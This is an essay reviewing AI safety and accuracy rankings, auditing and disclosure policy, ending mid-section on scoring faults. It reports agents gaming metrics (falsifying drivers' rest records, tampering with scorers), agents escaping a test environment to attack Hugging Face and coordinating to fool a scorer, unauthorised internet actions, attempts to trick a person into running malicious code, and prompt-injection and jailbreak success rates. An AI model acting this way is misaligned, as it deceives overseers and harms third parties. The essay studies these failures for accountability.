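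The objection to private reporting is stronger when nothing becomes public later. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed what 13 organisations disclose, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. It accepts that reporting security incidents, privately or publicly, speeds up the detection of threats, but finds that broader harms to users and society are often overlooked. One would expect channels designed for security flaws to miss these harms. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice has no vulnerability in the usual sense, so it's unclear who would send the developer a report or set a deadline.

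Secrecy also makes it harder to learn how to test models. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement. If only a developer and a few officials see the evidence, other researchers can't check the conclusion or improve on the method. A developer who is warned privately still answers to the public if the warning is published after a short deadline, but otherwise answers only to those officials.

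### Give outsiders access and make someone act

Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho compared audits in finance, food, health, the environment and other fields to see what makes outside scrutiny work. Their 2022 paper covers algorithms that select job applicants, show adverts or recognise faces, but most of their argument also applies to chatbots. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. Whether an audit succeeds depends on what the auditors examine, who chooses and pays them, what they can see, what professional standards they meet, and what has to happen afterwards.

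The evidence on how auditors are paid is especially good. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm they audited. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. They also propose an oversight board with power to discipline auditors.

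They call the lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Every audit system in their comparison gives the auditor some information that the public can't see. Outsiders who study AI systems often receive legal threats instead. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising algorithm. A company can also withhold most information from an auditor it invites. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed the documentation for just one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

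They consider protecting trade secrets a poor excuse for this, because companies can have their systems tested without handing them over. The US standards agency, for example, tests face recognition through a controlled interface.

Someone then has to follow up on the results. Raji and colleagues propose a register of audit results so that companies can't hide bad ones. The public, or approved applicants, could see at least a summary. They also want repeat audits. Repeated audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing adverts after it had said it would stop. Follow-up is easier when the question is precise. Asking whether a platform violates the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether there is bias, can lead to a court case instead of a discussion.

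Their evidence supports the claim that publicity works more reliably when outsiders have a right to inspect AI systems and someone has a duty to respond. It does not show that publicity is useless without a law. They credit outsiders who had no special access with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products, and one such project, the Gender Shades study of face recognition, exposed a failure that the government's own tests had missed. They also deliberately leave open whether the reforms should come from legislation, regulation or the industry itself.

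The same issues have arisen again with the access that AI developers now grant voluntarily. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will create meaningful oversight. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The rules don't cover recent jobs at a developer, past consulting or pending job offers. They also can't deal with the hope of future access, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient even if the developer doesn't pay them.

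Publishers of rankings mostly avoid this problem because they don't need the developer's goodwill, but they see much less than an evaluator inside the company. A legal right of access would allow evaluation that is both independent and thorough, which is probably the best argument for the fourth view.

Interest in such arrangements is growing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. The contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, who know the work well but whose organisations might be paid to do it. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how the state implements the act will affect AI governance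 well beyond California.

Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Companies don't make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A legal right of access would give auditors more to read, but no agreed way to judge that danger. Her objection is weaker for failures that testers already know how to count, such as cheating or helping with weapons.

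Raji and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks. Very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes, and compliance can be expensive. One study put the average cost of complying with the financial reporting rules of a 2002 US law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, at $2.2 million per listed company. That amount would matter to a start-up but hardly to a leading AI developer.

### The four questions that divide them

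Much of this disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

- Does a low rank identify a worse model? The case for publishing depends on it, and critics of rankings doubt it. Private reporting depends on it too, since a developer that receives too many false alarms will stop reading them.
- Do developers respond? If they make real repairs after a bad result, publicity is worth having even without a law. If they only learn to pass the test, the critics are right. It also matters whether a private warning would have brought the same repair.
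- Does anyone else act? A developer that ignores a bad result may still lose customers, face a lawsuit or hear from a regulator. If none of these happens, the case for legal access and a duty to act becomes much stronger.
- Does publication do harm of its own? It might guide attackers to weak models or give the top scorer an undeserved reputation for safety. If the harm is small, there is little reason to delay. If it is large, the answer may be to publish some kinds of failure and hold back others.

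## Widely used models that come last on safety tests

Whether a low rank identifies a worse model matters because some of the models that come last are widely used. The social network X offers Grok to its users, and Google has put Gemini into its search engine and phone software. A model that ranks low on safety can also be highly capable. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 for general ability, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Grok's list price was at least 60% below both. A company choosing an agent on ability and price could easily choose Grok without looking at a safety ranking.

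### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026. The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, which are the computer systems that the agent works in. Faisal lists three things that count as cheating: tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Each model attempts every variant of a scenario five times. The table shows selected results from the 20 models and leaves out three of the seven OpenAI and Anthropic models that took the top places:

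| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The precision of these figures depends on how much information the five repeats add. If each scenario has one variant and all 125 runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 60% for Grok and 54% to 71% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the repeats add no information, the intervals widen to about 31% to 71% for Grok and 44% to 82% for Gemini. Gray Swan's interval for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as 125 independent runs would give, so Gray Swan's intervals for the other models are probably close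 to the narrower ones.

Even the narrower intervals overlap. The 12-point gap between the bottom two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, is at the limit of what chance could produce, so it isn't clear that Gemini cheats more. It also isn't clear that Grok cheats more than the worst open-weight model. Both comparisons may be a little firmer than this calculation suggests, because every model faced the same scenarios, which cancels out some of the chance variation if they tend to cheat on the same ones. But no reasonable interval puts any of these three models near the leaders. The leaders are also hard to separate, since GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage over GPT-6.2 Sol is less than one run in 125.

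Cawley (2026) makes the case for testing such minor tasks in the title of an article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports this claim. Faisal cites Anthropic research published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

A good score on minor tasks is weaker evidence that a developer's models will behave well when the stakes are high. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Less than five months later, OpenAI had the best score in Gray Swan's ranking. Its newer models may well behave better, but Gray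 Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, which put models under very different pressures from those on a large group of agents trying to win a hacking test.

### Resistance to attackers

The order changes on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden malicious instructions. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the weakest. Faisal gives its failure rate as 94.3% over 15 attempts, which probably means an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once in 94.3% of cases.

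Nemotron also came last in a public contest that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. Participants tried to break 24 models without knowing which was which, so they couldn't single out a company they disliked. They succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against Nemotron and 0.3% against the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Most of the difference between the 11.4% and the 94.3% comes from the number of tries. An attacker who succeeds 11.4% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 84% of the time.

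Gray Swan also ranks 54 models by the chance that a single attempt gets past their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of attempts on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological test, and Gemini 4 Neon failed in 5.7% and 6.2%. Faisal reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, which these single-attempt rates don't measure.

There are so many tests that a headline writer can choose which model to report as last. Whitehead (2026) wrote in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst. That fits Nemotron's results on prompt injection, but the two models that cheated most are both closed.

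Gray Swan's independence is worth examining because OpenAI and Anthropic do so well on its cheating test. The company has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to developers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings to cite in model releases and a continuous supply of attacks for their safety teams to use in training.

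The training service could affect the ranking even if Gray Swan never favours a customer. A developer that has trained its models on Gray Swan's attacks will probably do better against similar attacks in the public tests. This would make the models safer, but the ranking would overstate how well they resist attacks from anyone else. The concern is greatest for prompt injection and misuse, where the test consists of attacks, and smaller for cheating, where no attacker is involved. Readers could judge the results better if each result came with a note on whether the developer was a customer.

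Gray Swan may also have a product in the rankings. Its December 2 changelog lists prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that Gray Swan added its own protection to Nvidia's model. If so, Gray Swan's product looks better when the ordinary version does worse. This doesn't make the 94.3% figure wrong, and Gray Swan publishes the data for each model for free, so others can check it for anything odd.

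### Dangerous requests to open-weight agents

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. It is best known for ranking models by the votes of users who don't know which model they are judging. Its first safety ranking of agents, published on December 3, 2026, is instead based on 735 dangerous requests. Arena put these to the 15 open-weight models in an environment with no internet connection, so that the agents couldn't access anyone's real accounts.

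Compliance ranged from 3.6% of runs for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, with an average of about 15%. The margin of error on MiniMax's score would be less than 4 points either way even if the five repeats of each request added no information, so its rate is clearly well above the average.

The failures of MiniMax M3.1 Flash cluster on certain requests. In five tries at each of the 735 requests, it complied at least once with 68.3% of them, and it complied with those requests in about 65% of tries. An attacker who finds one of them can therefore expect it to work again, but MiniMax also has a specific list of weaknesses to fix.

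Some of the clustering may come from the subject of the request. 凤凰网 reports that the models complied with 18.9% of requests about scams and 11.6% of those about cyberattacks. A scam often requires only a persuasive message, which looks much like ordinary office work, so scams may be harder for a model to detect.

Models that began by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. The first step may only reveal what the model was already going to do, since a model that is going to refuse will usually say so in words, and one that is going to help will usually start work. These figures therefore don't show that developers should make their agents stop and think before acting, though doing so might help.

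The ranking could make a model look better than it is in two ways. The judge model checked whether the agent had actually helped, so an agent that tried to help and failed might count as safe. This would favour less capable models and may explain some of Inkling 2 Small's lead. The ranking also does not account for over-refusal, unlike the safety index from Artificial Analysis.

Arena calls the ranking a preview. Nobody replied to the agents during the test, whereas a real user could argue with a refusal. Arena says people use its agent service for help with code, research, documents and data. Test requests that turn up alongside such work are a good guide to everyday misuse but a poor guide to what a professional criminal would try.

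MiniMax advertises M3.1 Flash as a large advance in agent work, coding, operating a computer and cybersecurity, at a 70% lower cost. These skills make an agent more useful to honest customers, but they also make the model's safety score matter more, because a more capable agent can do more harm when it agrees to a request it should have refused.

### Antisemitism and safeguards against misuse

In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an index of how well six leading models recognise and counter prejudice and extremism. Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 out of 100, and Grok came last with 21.

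The index covers prejudice against Jews, hostility to Zionism and extremism more generally. People disagree strongly about when criticism of Israel or Zionism becomes prejudice, so a model could lose points for an answer that many readers would accept. This is a good reason not to rely on small differences in the index, but it is unlikely to explain Grok's last place. If the questions about Zionism made up a third of the score, they could account for at most 33 of the 59 points between Claude and Grok. Luck is even less likely to explain a gap that large.

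Grok also came last in FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking of safeguards against misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* placed Grok 4.5 below Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both well behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Other tests of how agents behave

Two research benchmarks measure behavior similar to that in Gray Swan's cheating test, although both used older models. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent running a trucking business has to keep on-time deliveries above 98%. Drivers' compulsory rest breaks would cause delays, so the agent entered false rest records in the compliance database, according to *Benchmark Shows AI Agents Will Game Their Own Metrics When Under Pressure*.

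ODCV-Bench presents its scenarios in two ways, either explicitly instructing the agent to improve the figure or only putting it under pressure to do so. This helps show whether an agent breaks rules because someone demanded a result or does so without an explicit demand. A marker grades the severity of the misconduct from 0 to 5, and the published rate is the share of scenarios graded 3 or higher. Among 12 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest, at 71.4%. With only 40 scenarios, the margin of error on Gemini's rate could be as much as 14 points either way, much smaller than the 70-point gap between the two models.

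A different developer, DeepSeek, came last on the second benchmark. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check, working out the answer from information stored near the task, or tampering with the code that marks the work. It can also chain tasks to imitate a longer job. Among 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the cheating rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

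The worst model on *Reward Hacking Benchmark* thus had a rate that would not worry most of Google's rivals on ODCV-Bench, but comparing the two rates doesn't show which models are safer. On ODCV-Bench, an agent that stays honest misses its target, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers a shortcut on a job the agent could also do properly. Even the same model would probably misbehave more often on ODCV-Bench.

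Anthropic and OpenAI look much less impressive in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In August 2026, the institute reported that agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet. They had also tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Most of the actions came from an agent that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple came from one that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*). The institute had not expected behaviour this serious.

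The institute then tested OpenAI's next major model before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The tests were simulated, and the institute had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result shows what the model would attempt rather than what a customer would see.

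About two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Gray Swan's cheating test. The later model may have improved, and the tasks were very different, so the two results don't conflict. An agent on a hacking assignment already has a reason to attack something, and the test is whether it stays within the permitted targets. Most of Gray Swan's scenarios give the agent no reason to attack anything. Gray Swan's result is somewhat reassuring for a company that wants an agent to tidy its files, but the institute's result is more relevant to one that wants an agent to test its network security.

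The August incident involved only Anthropic and OpenAI agents, and the September comparison was only between OpenAI models, so the institute's findings are not evidence that Grok or Gemini would have done better.

### Which developers came last

The table leaves out the institute's findings, because neither ranks the main developers against each other.

| Test | Models | Best result | Last place | Developer in last place |
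|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Defamation League, January 2026 | 6 | Claude, 80 out of 100 | Grok, 21 out of 100 | xAI |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | 4 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | xAI |
| Gray Swan, cheating, December 2026 | 20 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | Google |
| ODCV-Bench, rule-breaking under pressure | 12 | Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 71.4% | Google |
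| Gray Swan, prompt injection, December 2026 | not stated | Newest Gemini models among the best | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% | Nvidia |
| Gray Swan, public contest, November 2026 | 24 | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% | Nvidia |
| 凤凰网 on Arena's ranking, December 2026 | 15 | Inkling 2 Small, 3.6% | MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 44.2% | MiniMax |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0% | A DeepSeek model, 13.9% | DeepSeek |

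Five developers came last on at least one test, but xAI often ranked low. It came last on two tests and next to last on Gray Swan's cheating test, and it had no model in Arena's ranking or *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

If the order on each test were random, a given model would come last of six, last of four and in the bottom two of 20 about once in 240 times. Four developers took part in all three tests, so the chance that any of them would do this badly is about one in 60. This figure is rough, partly because some developers entered several models, but bad luck is still a poor explanation. The tests also cover quite different failures and several versions of Grok, which suggests that the cause is something in how xAI develops its models, such as how much effort it puts into safety training, rather than a fault in one release.

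Google's record is more mixed. Its models came last on two tests of how agents behave and next to last on FAR.AI's test of safeguards, but its newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions. On the cheating test, its Gemini 4 Neon even did better than Claude Opus 5.

The developers in first place vary less from test to test than those in last place. An Anthropic or OpenAI model came first on every test that included them, except possibly on prompt injection. These results shouldn't be treated as a general guarantee of safety, since the institute found that both companies' agents took unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests.

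Price may partly explain some of the last places. Two of the last-place models have "Flash" in their names, which developers commonly use for a fast, cheap version of a model. Grok was also much cheaper than its closest competitors in August. A developer competing on price might spend less on safety training, or a smaller model might be worse at recognising dangerous requests. But Arena's best model was also small, so a cheap model probably doesn't have to rank low.

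## Widely used models that come last on accuracy tests

The safety rankings leave out the most common chatbot failure, a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Accuracy rankings often put different products at the bottom. Gemini came last in a large study of AI answers about the news, while Perplexity, an AI search service, did well. In an audit of how often chatbots repeat false claims, Gemini did well and Perplexity came second to last.

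### Answers to news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an association of public broadcasters. Its 2025 study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences and ranged from how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

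Journalists from the broadcasters checked whether each of 2,709 answers was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster, and gave enough context. On each point, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one point.

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Chance is unlikely to explain Gemini's last place, because the gap between Gemini and Copilot would be more than three standard errors even if the 22 broadcasters' repeats of each question added no information.

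Gemini came last because of its sourcing. Journalists found significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for the other two assistants. These issues included giving no source and citing a page that did not support the claim. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as fact and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of it. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. That range is too narrow to rank them on accuracy, and it means that a headline saying Gemini gets three quarters of news questions wrong would be false.

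Bad sourcing is a fault because it stops readers from checking the answer, but the study may give it more prominence than most users would. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people give. The markers also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants used.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, that drop would be more than three standard errors. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which would probably make any improvement look smaller. The drop in significant accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. Gemini's sourcing barely changed, with significant issues in 47%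 of its answers to the BBC. The international figure of 45% is not comparable with the BBC's earlier 51%, because it covers other languages and broadcasters.

In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Repeating false claims

NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and sells its data, including to AI developers who use it to train and restrict their models. It also audits chatbots by testing them on false claims that are spreading at the time. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt: those from innocent users, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and those from people who want to spread it. Some observers object that the last two provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that people do use chatbots in these ways, which is fair, but the overall score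 then mixes an accuracy problem, misinforming honest readers, with a safety problem, writing propaganda on request.

For the first year, NewsGuard published only averages. It argued that every major chatbot repeated false claims, and that singling out the worst would draw attention away from the faults they shared. It said that with social media, "naming and shaming" one company at a time could make it seem that a single platform could fix a problem built into the whole industry. It also hoped that anonymity would encourage the companies to work with it.

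When an audit reports only an average, no company has a score of its own to explain. After NewsGuard's anonymised audit of ten companies' chatbots in June 2024, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre invited all ten companies to respond, but none did, according to its page *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

In September 2025, NewsGuard changed its policy and named the ten chatbots in its August audit (NewsGuard, 2025). Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said the stakes had "grown too high" and that naming the chatbots would give the public, journalists and policymakers a clear view. NewsGuard also said that after a year it had enough data on each company to draw conclusions.

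Inflection's Pi and Perplexity did worst, repeating false claims in 56.67% and 46.67% of answers, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot did so in 40%. The Decoder reports the lowest rates as 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini.

These percentages are less precise than they look. All are multiples of one thirtieth, which fits ten false claims with three prompts each. With 30 answers per model, the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 73% for Pi, 30% to 64% for Perplexity and 3% to 26% for Claude. The real intervals are probably wider, because results for the three prompts about one claim are likely to be correlated. The audit is therefore good evidence that Claude did better than Pi, but not that Pi did worse than Perplexity or even ChatGPT. These scores came from one month, and a year of data might support finer distinctions.

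In the broadcasters' study about three months earlier, Perplexity had the best overall result and Gemini had the worst. The two studies' results can both be right, because the broadcasters asked ordinary questions and graded the answers' sources strictly, while NewsGuard chose subjects on which false information was already circulating.

NewsGuard now publishes quarterly. The January edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots, with DeepSeek added, and found that they repeated false claims just over 28% of the time on average. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products in May, according to the June announcement of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The public pages for both editions name the products but not their scores, and readers must fill in a form to get the full reports. Readers can't tell from these pages whether Pi or Perplexity has improved.

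The most recent results are more encouraging. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the chatbots, in the rest of its title, as having done "surprisingly well". NPR was more wary of the AI summaries that some search engines put above their results. This matters to anyone relying on a chatbot ranking, because many people read these summaries without ever opening a chatbot.

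### Fewer refusals and more searching

The average rate of false claims in NewsGuard's audits rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, although the models had become more capable. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise to a trade-off in which chatbots began to search the web and stopped declining questions about the news. They declined 31% of prompts in the 2024 audit and none in the 2025 audit.

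By a rough calculation, about 8 points of the 17-point rise come from chatbots answering more often, and the other 9 from chatbots answering less accurately. In 2024 they answered 69% of prompts and repeated false claims on 18%, so 26% of their answers contained false claims. At that rate, answering every prompt would have raised the share of prompts with false claims from 18% to 26%. Answering more often could explain more than 8 points of the rise, because the questions that chatbots used to decline were probably the harder ones.

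If refusals also count as failures, the result reverses: the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, and the share of prompts on which chatbots corrected the false claim rose from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly says that the changes made chatbots more useful for some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much worse it is to mislead someone than to not answer.

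The choice of claims may explain some of the change too. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a failure rate, including refusals, of 25% in July, down from 40% in June. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. NewsGuard tests claims that are new at the time, so one batch can easily be harder than the next. This makes comparisons between months less reliable than comparisons between chatbots in the same month.

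Searching the web can make a chatbot less accurate about a newly invented story, because there may be few reliable pages about it and most of the results come from the people who invented it. For example, a fake news report used AI-generated audio to make it seem that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated the story as fact, and that several linked to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. Claude was one of the six, even though it had the best score in the audit. NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, so a chatbot that treats repetition as confirmation is easy to fool.

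Outdated news can mislead a model, as propaganda can. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot's response to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later, which is too large a change to be luck. The change is harder to explain in Perplexity's case because it was already built around web search in 2024, so starting to search can't be the reason. It may have become worse at choosing pages, or propagandists may have become better at getting theirs found.

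### Longer answers and invented details

A model can also make things up when it is given a reliable text, which researchers call hallucination. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, ranks models by how often they add unsupported content to a summary. It asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles, using only the information in each one. Vectara's own judge model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

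When Vectara launched the current version of the ranking in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, came first with a rate of 3.3%. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The ranking tests models on so many articles that chance explains very little of these differences.

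Summary length may account for more. Vectara marks each summary as a whole, so a longer one has more chances to fail. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing something unsupported, a 5-sentence summary would fail about 5% of the time and a 15-sentence one about 14%, even though both were written with equal care. Vectara limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length, but models may use different amounts of that allowance. Readers can check this in the average summary lengths that Vectara reports.

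A knowledgeable model is also at a disadvantage because it may add a true fact that isn't in the article. That breaks the instructions, and the judge may mark the summary as a hallucination. This standard is right for a lawyer who needs a faithful summary of a contract, but failing it doesn't show that a model tells its users more falsehoods. The judge also makes mistakes, and researchers from Vectara and three universities examine its difficulties in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

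Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model could improve its rank by declining the hardest articles. The chart of the top 25 limits this effect by including only models that answered at least 95% of the time. A model with a 10% rate could still lower it to about 5.3% by declining 5% of the articles, if it would have hallucinated on every one it declined. No real model could choose them that well, but the answer rate is worth checking alongside the rank.

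### Guessing instead of declining

Most tests of knowledge count only right answers, so a guess can gain a point and never loses one. The EBU cites OpenAI researchers who argue that this is one reason why models guess instead of admitting uncertainty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test from Artificial Analysis that makes wrong answers cost as much as right ones earn. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them that it is better to decline than to be wrong. The score is

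100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A model neither gains nor loses points when it declines to answer or gives a partly right answer. A score of zero means that it gave as many wrong answers as right ones, and only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero.

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, shows how much the penalty matters. It tied with Grok 4 for the most right answers of any model. The table compares it with two Claude models, using shares of wrong answers calculated from the published rates and scores.

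| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |

Of the three models, GPT-5 gave the most right answers but has the lowest score. Haiku gave fewer than half as many right answers, and it ranks higher because it declined to answer so many of the questions it couldn't get right.

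The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5 stays first if the penalty is less than about a sixth of a point, and it falls behind Haiku at about five sixths. Above about two points, Haiku also overtakes Opus.

The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). Artificial Analysis deducts one point, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold might be fine for a pub quiz, but a nurse asking about a drug dose would want a much higher one. A penalty of nine points would raise it to 90%.

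A penalty can also rank a useless model highly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

Models now do much better. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, scoring 67 and answering 79% of questions correctly. This version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Training on the test questions doesn't seem to be a serious problem so far. Models trained on the public questions should do noticeably better on those than on the private ones, but across 86 models the two scores differed by only 0.2 points on average.

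Artificial Analysis also ranks models by hallucination rate, which it defines more narrowly than Vectara does. Among the questions a model didn't get right, it is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable has the best overall score, but its accuracy and score imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or 57% of those it didn't get right. It therefore still usually gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8%. A model can do well on this measure by declining often, even if it gets few questions right.

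In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.20 the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 17%, although other versions of Grok came last or close to last on several safety tests. A company that wanted a model to admit when it doesn't know something could have had good reason to choose Grok, even if the company would not trust it to run unsupervised on its computers.

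## Whether a low rank identifies a worse model

These rankings could all be right despite Grok's mixed record, since a model can admit what it doesn't know and still cheat on its tasks. A low rank is misleading when the model ranks low for a reason other than the failure being measured. For example, the publisher may have misread its answers, or the models above it may have recognised the test and behaved unusually well. Chance and judge error can also distort the order, though mostly between models with similar scores.

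### Faults in the scoring

The clearest example of a scoring fault comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models by their ability on several tests. One test, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 difficult problems at school and university level. Models had to put their final answer in a sentence with fixed wording, and a program searched for that sentence and checked the answer.

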